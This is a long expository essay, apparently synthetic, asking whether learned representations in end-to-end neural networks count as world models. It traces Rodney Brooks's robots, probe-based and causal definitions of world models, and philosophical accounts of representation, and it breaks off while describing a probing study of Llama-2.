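# Whether learned distributed representations in end-to-end networks count as world models

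## Brooks's case against a central world model, and what end-to-end training changed

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system's internal description of its surroundings, which it uses to decide what to do. The idea is older than the field. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out several actions there and pick the best one before moving, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Early AI programmers took the idea literally, deciding which facts about the world mattered and writing the model by hand.

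Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, spent the later 1980s arguing against central world models and building robots to support his argument. His best-known paper on this, *Intelligence Without Representation*, was published in 1991 but complete by 1987. It describes robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Each part of a robot dealt directly with the world instead of passing descriptions to the other parts.

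Most of AI has since moved to neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples or by trial and error. Many of these networks work well even though nobody designed any part of them to model the world. Their success seems to support Brooks's case, unless training has produced such a model inside them.

### The design Brooks attacked

In the standard robot of the time, sensors took readings, a perception program turned them into a description of the scene, a planner used the description to work out a plan, and motors carried it out. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) calls this the sense-model-plan-act framework. A prominent example was Shakey, a wheeled robot at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s. A separate computer analysed pictures from Shakey's television camera and merged the results into a store of logical sentences about the rooms. A planning program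 called STRIPS then worked out a sequence of actions from those sentences, without needing to check the actual world.

Shakey worked in rooms that its builders had prepared. The walls were one colour and carefully lit, with dark baseboards to mark where the floor began. The only objects were large blocks and wedges, with each face painted a different colour so the edges were easy to find. The Cart, a similar robot at Stanford, failed when the sun moved, because the shifting shadows caused errors in its estimate of its position. All of these machines were very slow, and most of the computing time went into perception and building the model, with little left for planning or acting.

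Brooks did not believe that computer vision would ever deliver complete models of realistic scenes, and he thought robots could do without them. Some of his best evidence came from other people's work. In the early 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a vehicle meant to drive along a paved road in daylight. The first attempts built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path through it, but the modelled roads were absurdly wrong. Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon University then dropped the road model. Their programs identified the road region in the camera image and steered to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully. This supports Brooks's view, though road following suits this approach because nearly all the information needed is in front of the camera.

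Brooks also objected that researchers did the abstraction themselves, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search" (quoted in Jordanous, 2020, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*). A program might represent a chair with only two facts, that a person can sit on it and that a person can stand on it, because researchers had already discarded everything else about chairs.

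### Allen's three layers

Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, replaces separate perception and planning parts with layers that run at the same time, each a complete path from sensing to action. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how this worked in Allen, the first robot from his laboratory. Allen had sonar range sensors and odometry, which uses the turning of a robot's wheels to estimate how far it has travelled.

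The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the distance. For echoes from distances *dᵢ* in directions *uᵢ*, the total push was proportional to −Σ *uᵢ*/*dᵢ*². When the total passed a threshold, the robot moved in the direction of the total push. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead while it was moving forward. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody walked up, then move quickly away.

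The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it generated a random heading and added it to the push from the obstacles, and the sum replaced the command from the layer below. The stop reflex kept working. The third layer used the sonars to find distant places and replaced the random heading with one towards them. Since the obstacle pushes still went into the sum, Allen rarely followed the top layer's heading exactly. The top layer received no report of these detours, but it compared the odometry with the intended course and sent down corrections.

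When an upper layer sent a message, it replaced the lower layer's messages on that wire for two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds in most of the laboratory's robots. Unless the upper layer kept sending, the lower layer's own messages then went through again. This is why the lower layers can still work without the upper ones. Allen still avoids people if its two upper layers are removed, whereas Shakey without its planner would have had no actions to carry out.

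Jonathan Connell's robot Herbert, from the same laboratory, pushed the approach further. Herbert collected empty soda cans, but it kept no internal record for longer than three seconds, and the modules that produced its behaviour did not communicate with each other. When the can-finding module had lined the robot up with a can, the wheels stopped, and the arm's modules, which monitored the wheels, started to reach. The hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between the fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Brooks reports over 100 successful pickups and many hours of navigation, but says Herbert completed the whole job only "in one finale".

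### Four claims that come apart

Brooks drew at least four conclusions from these robots, and his papers tend not to separate them. The robots support some of the conclusions much better than others.

The most modest claim is that nobody needs to *design* a world model for a robot to act competently. Allen, Herbert and the road vehicles support it by showing that a robot can do certain tasks without one. Brooks wrote that for the time being researchers could only hope to show that some approach was sufficient for interesting behaviour, and that neither side could show that an approach was necessary. He also conceded that nobody could yet say whether his approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems. The claim does not cover what a system might build for itself if it could learn.

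Brooks also claimed that there should be no *central* model, meaning no single description that many parts of the system consult. In his robots, the data were distributed over many small computing elements, with no central point of control. As part of his case, he cited a neurological patient, TOB, who could talk about where dolphins live and how people train them when shown a picture of one, but thought a dolphin was a fish or a bird when asked in words. Brooks reasoned that if the brain kept its facts about dolphins in one store, the way the question was asked should not matter so much. A system without a central model could still contain many models, as long as they were partial and distributed across the system.

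The slogan "the world is its own best model" is a claim about memory. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it appropriately and often enough does not need a stored copy. Herbert, for example, navigated by rules such as turning left after going south through a door. It switched to a different set of rules for the way home when its fingers were holding a can, so it did not need to remember that the outward trip was over. It is harder to see how this approach extends to things that are out of sight, far away or merely possible. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Jordanous quotes, called tasks about such things "representation-hungry" and expected to find more inner models as robots took them on.

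Brooks's boldest claim is that representations exist only for observers, who read them into a machine when they watch it or look inside it. His favourite illustration was again Herbert, which looked as if it was planning paths and building maps but did neither. Herbert is a good warning against judging a machine by its behaviour, but the example works against the general claim. Brooks knew that Herbert had no map because he knew what was inside it, and observers could be wrong about the map only if there was a fact about Herbert for them to get wrong. He also argued that, with a suitable mapping, one can find representations almost anywhere, and that argument needs a separate answer.

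### The partial models he allowed

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks says that he rejected traditional schemes of representation and explicit representations of goals, but that there can be "representations which are partial models of the world". Critics had taken *Intelligence Without Representation* to say that a robot should contain no representation of the world at all, and he calls that criticism invalid.

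His example is Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in the same laboratory. Toto wandered through offices, following walls and furniture, while one of its layers detected landmarks such as corridors. For each new landmark, a free node in a network of small identical machines became its node and linked itself to the nodes of neighbouring landmarks. The nodes kept track of the robot's position by passing messages to predict the next landmark and checking the prediction against the detector. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer excited the node for the destination. The excitation spread through the links, adding up path length, and its arrival at the robot's current node indicated which way to go for the shortest path.

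So Toto had a map, tracked its position on it, and predicted what it would meet next, as Brooks acknowledges. He denies only that this required a central, symbolic or "manipulable" representation. By "manipulable" he means a data structure that a separate program reads and edits, whereas Toto's map did the path planning itself.

In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, the philosopher Müller (2007) finds Brooks's papers inconsistent about representation. Brooks says that he does without representations, then that he does without "explicit" or "central" ones, and in describing Allen he uses the phrase "internal representation" for the pushes from the sonar echoes. Müller concludes that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that they differ from it in rejecting central control. That seems right about the machines. Toto is hard to reconcile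 with the idea that sensing can replace memory, and a map whose nodes make predictions and check them is hard to dismiss as something an observer imagined. The objection to a central model holds up better. Even the claim about design is less clear-cut than it looks, because although Toto filled in its own map, Matarić designed the machinery for mapping.

### What changes when the network is trained

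Brooks worked during a revival of neural networks, but he states in a footnote to *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that his work is "completely unrelated" to them. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, he remarks that connectionists, as people then called neural network researchers, seemed to hope that distributed representations would "spontaneously arise" from their networks. He did not share this hope because he thought representations were unnecessary and present only for the observer. Researchers can now test whether such representations have arisen in real networks. An imaginary robot that drives down a corridor to a charging station can illustrate most of the terms needed to understand these tests.

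A *network* is a large set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. The corridor robot's network takes in camera pixels and outputs two wheel speeds. An *activation* is the number a unit computes for a particular input, perhaps 0.7 when the camera faces a doorway and 0.1 when it faces a blank wall. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every picture.

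A network usually encodes a fact such as "there is a doorway on the left" in a *distributed representation*, which is a pattern over many units rather than the activity of a single one. The pattern might span 200 units, each of which also helps to encode other information, such as how bright the corridor is.

*End-to-end training* means adjusting all the weights together to improve the final output. If the robot misses the charging station, training adjusts every weight between the pixels and the wheels according to how much it contributed to the error. Nobody labels doorways or assigns a unit to represent them. An engineer who first trained a doorway detector and then wrote steering rules for its output would not be training the system end to end.

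The corridor network is a *controller*, or policy, which is a system that maps observations, and possibly memory, to actions. Allen, which Brooks wired by hand, was also a controller. A *sequence model* is a network trained to predict the next item in a series. For example, a sequence model trained on chess games in written notation can take a game's opening moves and output a likely next move, though it has never received a board as input.

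Researchers mostly use two tools to find out what such networks contain. A *probe* is a simple function, often a weighted sum, that they train to predict a chosen fact from the activations, such as whether there is a doorway on the corridor robot's left. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, though the network may not be using it. An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations so that they correspond to a doorway on the right, leaves the camera picture unchanged, and checks whether the robot steers as if the doorway had moved.

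Brooks had practical reasons to doubt that trained networks would get far in robots. Back propagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's error, was slow, needed tuning by hand and could settle on poor solutions. The networks of 1991 also needed "extensive front and back ends" to connect them to the world. The complaint about slowness is weaker today, but Brooks still makes the one about front ends. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), he argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that speech recognition, image labelling and large language models all succeeded because engineers had paired learning with carefully designed, domain-specific front ends, and that humanoids that learn from video lack the touch and force data that dexterity depends on.

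Even in end-to-end systems, engineers choose the sensors and the form in which data arrive. But preprocessing that cleans up sound or splits text into pieces does not describe rooms, roads or chessboards, so if such a description appears deeper in the network, it came from training.

### Two readings of the same success

A version of this dispute arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward. Model-based systems plan with a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that this model is either supplied by the designers or learned by a dedicated module. Model-free systems have no such module, and training shapes their actions directly.

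Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, put both readings of the model-free successes next to each other. On the first, Brooks's view "has largely been borne out", because model-free agents now generalise across a wide range of tasks and environments with no explicit model. On the second, these agents may have learned *implicit* world models, which training produced without a designer assigning any part of the network to the job. Li and colleagues likewise mention reports of map-like activity inside navigation agents that had no map module. (Usage varies. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) keeps "implicit" for world knowledge held in learned representations, with no internal simulator that plays events forward.)

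Good performance cannot decide between the two, because both predict it. Brooks's original argument cannot decide between them either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) observes that he argued against representations that engineers choose and design, which leaves open the possibility that successful systems rely on implicit ones. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that with enough varied data a world model will "spontaneously congeal" inside a network, which is close to the hope that Brooks attributed to the connectionists. The same article is critical of the results so far, and describes what today's language models learn as "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that need not agree with each other.

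Brooks's claims are therefore better judged separately. Suppose the corridor robot passes two junctions that look identical but require different turns, and it turns correctly at each. The image is the same both times, so the robot must have retained some information from its route. For this robot, at least, frequent sensing has not replaced memory. The claim that nobody needs to design a model still stands, because nobody designed whatever the robot is using. A probe that reads the robot's position from its activations will do little to persuade a defender of the observer claim, who can reply that the researcher chose what to look for. An intervention that shifts the encoded position and makes the robot take the other junction's turn would be harder to dismiss.

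Even then, it would still be an open question whether the network has a central model. It might keep one record of position that steering, speed control and obstacle avoidance all use, or several rough records in different places that are sometimes inconsistent. Brooks could accept the scattered version, as he already had in Toto.

Sequence models complicate the role of memory. A network that predicts chess moves can receive the full list of past moves at every step, so in one sense it needs no memory. But the input doesn't include the board position. The network must either compute the position from the moves or rely on regularities in the notation without representing the board.

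## What a network must contain to have a world model

Researchers do not yet agree on what would count as a chess network having worked out the board position, so they cannot say whether one has. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition of "world model". In reinforcement learning, the term usually means a learned model of how states change, combined with a predictor of reward. People also apply it to video generators that do not model actions and to the internal representations of language models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes between classifying such systems by what they do and by how they represent what they know. The disagreement with Brooks is about whether and how end-to-end networks represent the world.

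### Reading the world from the activations

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg base their definition of a world model on the idea of a probe. The definition starts with a world, *W*, which can be anything that has states. Their example is a living room with a robot vacuum cleaner. An observation function, *α*, turns the state of the room into an input *X*, in this case a camera image. The first part of the network, *f₁*, turns the image into activations *Z*, and the rest, *f₂*, turns those activations into an output *Y*, the signals to the motors.

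The world model, *M*, is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. There are two routes to this description. A person can look at the room and mark the robot's position on the plan, which is a map *φ₁* from *W* to *M*. A researcher can also read the position from the activations with a probe, which is a map *g* from *Z* to *M*. The activations contain the world model if both routes lead to the same place:

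*g*(*f₁*(*α*(*w*))) = *φ₁*(*w*) for every state *w* of the world.

Both maps have to be simple, and the researcher has to define "simple" in advance. For *g*, it often means a weighted sum of the activations or the value of a single unit. Without this restriction every network would qualify, because a researcher could pick any *g* and define *M* as its output. A very complicated probe could also compute the robot's position itself, using raw image data that the network had merely passed along. Simplicity is harder to define for *φ₁*, because nobody can write down a real living room as a mathematical object. Li and colleagues suggest using descriptions that people can understand and having human labellers apply them, but they admit that this is vague.

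Their worked example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit in this network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with state-of-the-art accuracy. The world here includes the reviewers and their feelings, *X* is the text of the review, and *Y* is the next character. *M* is the writer's sentiment, *φ₁* is a human labeller's judgement of it, and *g* reads off the one unit. So the network had a tiny world model that covered only the writer's sentiment.

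Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, and Li and colleagues accept approximations. They think a probe that is far from perfect but does much better than chance can be evidence of a world model. However, such a model only partly explains what the network does, and rules of thumb may explain the rest. They also add conditions to exclude models that were already present in the input or that the required output makes inevitable.

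### Whether the network uses what it contains

A probe can easily succeed on information that the network doesn't use, because a weighted sum over thousands of units can pick out many facts that have nothing to do with the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats the claim that a network forms a representation as separate from the claim that the network uses it.

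Radford's team therefore intervened on the sentiment neuron. When they held its value at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. Li and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let *h* be a map that extracts some aspect of the output, here the sentiment of the generated text as people judge it. The model is *causal* if there is a map *φ₂* from the model to that aspect such that

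*h*(*f₂*(*z*)) = *φ₂*(*g*(*z*)).

In words, the value of the model is enough to predict that aspect of what the network does. The aspect has to vary, or the condition would be trivial. Li and colleagues also recommend using interventions to test the equation on activations that no real input produced. On ordinary inputs alone, the neuron and the output could agree because something else in the network caused both.

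A *causally complete* model determines the whole output, so that *f₂*(*z*) = *φ₂*(*g*(*z*)). The sentiment neuron falls well short of this, because a reviewer's mood does not determine the next letter. Li and colleagues think a complete model may be possible in small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face, but they doubt that anyone will find one in ChatGPT. In general-purpose systems, they expect at most models that operate only on some kinds of input. They also mention a later paper that questions how much the sentiment neuron contributes to prediction, though they consider the paper's results unclear.

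Failed interventions are hard to interpret. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer reads from and adds to a shared set of activations. The network may use a world model at several layers, so an edit at only one layer may have little effect even though the network relies on the world model.

### Why behaviour is a poor substitute

Good performance plays no part in this definition. Li and colleagues leave it out because a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. There are at most 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, so the table would fit on a phone. The program would never make a mistake, but it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game. Brooks made a similar point with the robot Herbert, which behaved as if it had a map but did not have one.

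Other researchers define world models by behaviour. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and assess a network by whether its outputs fit those rules. Nobody has to guess where the model is or choose a probe, and the test works on systems whose activations are secret. It also stays close to a reason people care about world models, which is that they can help with new tasks. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that Kepler and Newton both had models that worked very well on one task, but that Newton's ideas carried over to new ones.

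Li and colleagues also care about whether performance will carry over to new situations, so the two camps differ less than their definitions suggest. The lookup table matters less as the world gets bigger, because no table could hold all the games of chess. A network that plays legally in positions far from its training data must be doing something other than looking up the answer. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence that the network contains some model, but it does not show where the model is or what changing it would do. A large enough collection of rules of thumb can also pass for a model until a test includes a case the rules do not cover.

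### Getting the transitions right

Li and colleagues leave actions for future work. By their definition, a network can have a model of a chessboard without being able to work out what a move would do to it. This is a state model. World models in reinforcement learning are normally dynamics models, which also track how actions change the state.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give an exact condition for this. Let *s* be the state of the world, *a* an action, and *f*(*s*, *a*) the state that results. Let *r*(*s*) be the activations that the network has when the world is in state *s*, so that *r* covers both the sensors and the part of the network that processes their readings. Finally, let *f̂* be the internal transition, which takes activations and an action and returns predicted activations. The internal transition is correct if

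*f̂*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) for every state *s* and action *a*.

On the left, the network encodes the state and then predicts the effect of the action internally. On the right, the action happens and the network encodes the result. For a robot, the left side is its prediction with the camera covered, and the right side is its actual activations after it has moved and taken another picture. A researcher can compare the two without knowing the true state of the world.

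Because the equation holds for every state, it also holds for sequences of actions. After two actions,

*f̂*(*f̂*(*r*(*s*), *a₁*), *a₂*) = *r*(*f*(*f*(*s*, *a₁*), *a₂*)),

and so on for any number of steps. An exact model therefore never drifts during a rollout, in which each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. An approximate model can drift badly, since every step inherits the errors of the steps before it.

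A network can satisfy the equation while containing no information about the world. If it produces the same activations whatever the state of the world, then predicting "no change" is always correct. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider rule this out by requiring *r* to be injective, meaning that different states of the world always produce different activations. They call a model that meets both conditions *faithful*. They want the second condition so that the model keeps all the information about the state and can serve any task in that world.

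Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, also requires a state that evolves over time and reflects the consequences of actions, but disagrees that it should preserve everything. Kim considers a state better when it keeps what its task requires and discards what interferes with that task. For example, a state built for control can leave out details that a realistic picture would need.

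Kim's standard seems more reasonable for deciding whether an end-to-end network has any world model at all. Training on one task puts little pressure on a network to keep the colour of the walls, and it would be strange to say that a robot had no model of a building just because the colour was missing. The stricter condition suits a model that people intend to reuse for tasks they have not thought of yet. The equation is also harder to test in an end-to-end controller, because a researcher would first have to find which function is *f̂*, and there might not be one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider know which function it is because they study systems with a designated transition component.

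### Maps, orreries and simulators

Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, suggests treating "being a model" as a matter of degree. He ranks models by which questions a user can answer with them and how much work that takes, using models of the solar system as examples.

A map of the planets can show how much farther from the Sun Saturn is than Mercury, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can show this because turning the crank moves the planets along their orbits. But the orbits are built into the gears, so the owner would have to rebuild the orrery to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. A physics simulator that computes the gravitational pull of every body on every other can also answer this question, but it needs much more computation and much more work to set up the initial conditions. In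 *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a lookup table of memorised answers, an example from Andreas's writing that is weaker than any of these, and doubts whether it deserves to be called a model.

On this scale, a state model in Li and colleagues' sense is a map. Satisfying the transition equation requires at least an orrery, and in one respect more, because an orrery has only one "action", turning the crank, while the equation covers every action available to the agent. It does not require a full simulator, since a network could correctly predict the effect of every chess move without being able to work out what would happen if bishops moved like knights.

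Andreas also uses the scale to explain why editing a language model often gives inconsistent results. He and his colleagues could edit a model's activations so that it treated Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple, but its representation of Google did not change to match. He compares this with cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else. In August 2024 he placed language models generating ordinary text "somewhere between maps and orreries", and thought they might get further along the scale when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps.

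### Doing the work of a representation

Mitchell points out that a map or an orrery is useful only to somebody who can read it, and that it is unclear what acts as the reader inside a brain or a machine. Philosophers have long worked on a version of this problem, which Ramsey (2007) calls the job-description challenge in *Representation Reconsidered*. Anyone who says that a physical state is a representation should be able to explain how it serves as one in the system that contains it. It isn't enough for the state to be what Ramsey calls a relay circuit, which responds reliably to something and then causes something else.

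The light beam that made Herbert's hand close is a good example of a relay, because saying that its signal represents a can does not improve the explanation of how the hand worked. Yet the beam would pass the causal condition, since an engineer who faked the signal would see the hand close with no can there. The causal condition is therefore weaker than what Ramsey requires.

Ramsey thinks the symbols of classical AI meet the challenge when they are parts of an inner model, each standing in for some element of the thing modelled. He thinks the states in connectionist networks mostly fail it. He reports that when he asked connectionists in the 1980s how exactly their units functioned as representations, they usually shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?" Connectionists had few tools then for giving a better answer.

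Many philosophers now appeal to structural resemblance, the idea that a set of internal states represents a set of things in the world partly because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the surroundings. According to some theories of navigation, the rat's brain runs this network "offline" to find the shortest route to a goal, much as Toto did with its landmark nodes.

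Resemblance alone proves very little, because almost any structure resembles almost any other if their parts can be matched up freely enough. Most of these philosophers therefore add that the system must exploit the resemblance, meaning that its success at some task must depend on how closely its internal structure matches the relevant part of the world. For example, a rat that relies on an internal map gets lost more often when the map is distorted. Williams warns that a language model's activations may mirror some structure in the world only because both resemble a third structure, such as patterns in text, and that the resemblance to the text may explain the model's success.

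Facchin argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that even the most demanding version of this account counts some relays as representations. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions mirrors the order of temperatures, and the heating works only as long as this holds. If that makes the strip a representation, Ramsey's challenge excludes little. One possible response is to require more flexible use. Ward (2026) argues that a state that directs action is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. Toto's destination node seems to qualify, because it could bring the robot to the same place by different routes.

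Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria that researchers can apply to a network with probes and interventions. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The first two criteria closely match the conditions of Li and colleagues, but the third is new. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the mistake by saying that the model's activations represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if activations can misrepresent a word.

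Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion and objects to tying representation to one task, because this makes explanations less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds that criterion redundant for beliefs, and adds that a model's beliefs should be coherent and that the same method of reading them should work across subjects. The misrepresentation criterion is still worth keeping for the dispute with Brooks. If a robot drives into a wall because its activations represent it as being in the wrong room, the mistake is hard to explain as an observer's interpretation.

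### Four cells and two units

A very small robot can show how these tests differ. It lives in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a wall at each end and a charging station in cell 3. There is a lamp in the corridor, which is either on or off. The robot's network has two units between its camera and its wheels. If *c* is the number of the cell, and *b* is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, the activations are

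*z₁* = *c* + *b* and *z₂* = *c* − *b*.

With the lamp off, the two units take the values (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) for cells 1 to 4. With the lamp on, they take the values (2, 0), (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3). This is a distributed representation because neither unit alone identifies the cell. For example, a value of 3 on the first unit could mean cell 3 with the lamp off or cell 2 with the lamp on.

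The probe *g*(*z*) = (*z₁* + *z₂*)/2 recovers the correct cell from the network's state in all eight cases. For (4, 2), it gives 3. The network therefore contains a model of the robot's position in Li and colleagues' sense.

**Causal use.** Suppose the wheels turn right when *z₁* + *z₂* is less than 6, stop when it is 6, and turn left when it is more. With the robot in cell 2 and the lamp off, the activations are (2, 2), so the robot goes right towards the station. If a researcher adds 2 to each activation without changing the camera image, the activations become (4, 4) and the robot goes left, as it would from cell 4. The edit leaves *z₁* − *z₂* unchanged, so it does not change what the network encodes about the lamp. The model of position is also causally complete, because the cell determines the steering command and the network has no other output.

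A second hypothetical robot has the same two units but no control over its wheels. Its only output is a headlight, which comes on when *z₁* − *z₂* is 0, meaning the corridor is dark. The probe for position works just as well on this robot, but changing (2, 2) to (4, 4) has no effect on the headlight because this robot, unlike the first, doesn't use position.

**Correct transitions.** Suppose somebody covers the first robot's camera after it takes one picture. Its network then adds 1 to both units after each command to go right and subtracts 1 from both after each command to go left. In cell 2 with the lamp on, going right changes (3, 1) to (4, 2), which is the encoding of cell 3 with the lamp on, so the transition equation holds. It fails at the right-hand wall, where the real robot stays in cell 4. With the lamp off, the activations should remain (4, 4), but the rule changes them to (5,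 5), which the probe decodes as a fifth cell that does not exist. The rule also fails when the robot is told to go left at the left-hand wall. Of the 16 combinations of eight states and two commands, the rule is right in 12.

The robot's own behaviour would never reveal this fault, because it goes right only from cells 1 and 2 and left only from cell 4, and the rule is correct for those moves. But suppose a person takes over the controls in cell 3, drives the robot right twice and left once, and then hands control back. The robot has gone to cell 4, bumped into the wall and returned to cell 3, where the charging station is. Its activations are (4, 4), the code for cell 4, so it drives left, away from the station. This is misrepresentation in Harding's sense, and it explains the mistake. To fix the fault, a designer or further training would have to keep the units' activations unchanged when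 the robot pushes against a wall, which would bring the score to 16 out of 16.

The eight states produce eight different pairs of activations, so the repaired network is faithful by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition. A network that ignored the lamp and used (*c*, *c*) for its activations would still get every transition right with the repaired rule, and the robot would drive just as well. But that network would not be faithful, because its activations would be the same for a lit corridor and a dark one.

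Losing information about position is more serious. Suppose a third network encodes only whether the robot is to the left of the station, at it, or to the right of it. This is enough to steer perfectly. But cells 1 and 2 now produce the same activations, and no internal rule can both leave those activations unchanged when the robot moves right from cell 1 and change them when it moves right from cell 2. This network has a causally complete state model, but it cannot have a correct dynamics model.

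The table below ranks the criteria roughly by how much they rule out. The order is least strict in the middle, because causal completeness is about a network's outputs and correct transitions are about its predictions, and a network can have either without the other.

| Criterion | What must hold | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | The outputs suit the task | A table of eight pictures and their commands would pass |
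| Readable state | A simple probe recovers the state from the activations | Half the sum of the units gives the cell, even in the headlight robot |
| Causal use | Changing the encoded state changes some aspect of the output as predicted | Changing (2, 2) to (4, 4) reverses the steering |
| Causally complete use | The encoded state determines the whole output | The cell alone determines the steering command |
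| Correct transitions | *f̂*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) for every state and action | 12 of 16 cases before the repair, 16 after it |
| Correct transitions with no state lost | Different states also give different activations | Eight states give eight pairs of activations |

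## Whether the model is in the network or in the observer's mapping

A probe maps a network's activations to facts about the world, and a person chooses which facts and what kind of map. Brooks raised this problem about his own robots. He granted that somebody could call the numbers inside them implicit representations, but he thought one could define a representation in almost any system with an "appropriate mapping" of its states, so finding one would prove little.

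Such a mapping is easy to make, even for a kitchen clock. The clock's two hands have 720 positions, one for each minute of twelve hours. Suppose someone starts the clock at noon and records, every minute, which corridor cell the robot from the previous section is in. The finished table "decodes" the robot's position from the clock without error. But all the information about the robot is in the table, which stops working at midnight, when the hands start repeating their positions and the robot does something else.

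Kirsh (1991) gave an early reply in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*. He pointed out that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals covary with features of the environment, such as real edges. The clock has no such connection to the robot, because its hands would have moved the same way wherever the robot went. Kirsh concluded that if covariation is enough for representation, then Brooks needs representations too. He thought Brooks really meant to reject symbolic representations, which a system can combine and manipulate. For example, an agent with the concept "red" can apply it to both apples and paint. An edge detector's output is explicit information, but it is useful only within that stage of vision.

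Covariation does not depend on an observer, so Kirsh's point counts against Brooks's boldest claim. But if covariation is enough for representation, then representations are very common, because almost every activation in an end-to-end network covaries with the input, which covaries with the world. To attribute a model to the network, a researcher has to show that the network's own computation produced part of it.

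### Models that are already in the input

A powerful probe can construct a model that the network lacks, so the definition in the previous section allows only simple probes. But even a simple probe can mislead if the input already contains the model.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* illustrates this with a theorem that Floris Takens published around 1980. The theorem concerns a world whose state *x* is a list of *n* numbers that changes by a fixed smooth rule *F*. An instrument *α* reports only one number at each step, so the data are *α*(*x*), *α*(*F*(*x*)), *α*(*F*(*F*(*x*))) and so on. A single reading omits almost all the information about the state. But under mild conditions, windows of 2*n* + 1 consecutive readings correspond smoothly and one to one with states, so each window contains all of that information.

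A weight bobbing on a spring is an easy case. Its state is its height *p* and its velocity *v*. Suppose a camera records only the height, twelve times per bob. In suitable units, the next height is *p′* = 0.87*p* + 0.5*v*, and therefore

*v* = 2*p′* − 1.73*p*.

A single picture doesn't show the velocity, but a weighted sum of two heights gives it. The theorem guarantees only that five readings are enough, but two suffice here because this world is especially simple. A network that predicts the next height could copy its recent inputs into its activations, and a linear probe would find the velocity there. In more complicated worlds, the correspondence between windows and states can be highly nonlinear. A network that made it linear would have done something useful, even though the information was already in its inputs.

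Text also contains geographic information, because places in the same region tend to share vocabulary about language, culture and weather. By 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan had recovered the relative locations of cities from counts of how often words appear near each other. The geography that a probe finds in a language model may therefore be recoverable from simple word counts too.

### The maps in Llama-2

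The best-known case is from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, who set out to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta trained to predict text. They ran 39,585 place names through each model and saved the activations at the end of each name. If *A* is the table of activations, with one row per place, and *Y* is the table of true latitudes and longitudes, their probe is the set of weights *W* that minimises

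‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from memorising individual places.

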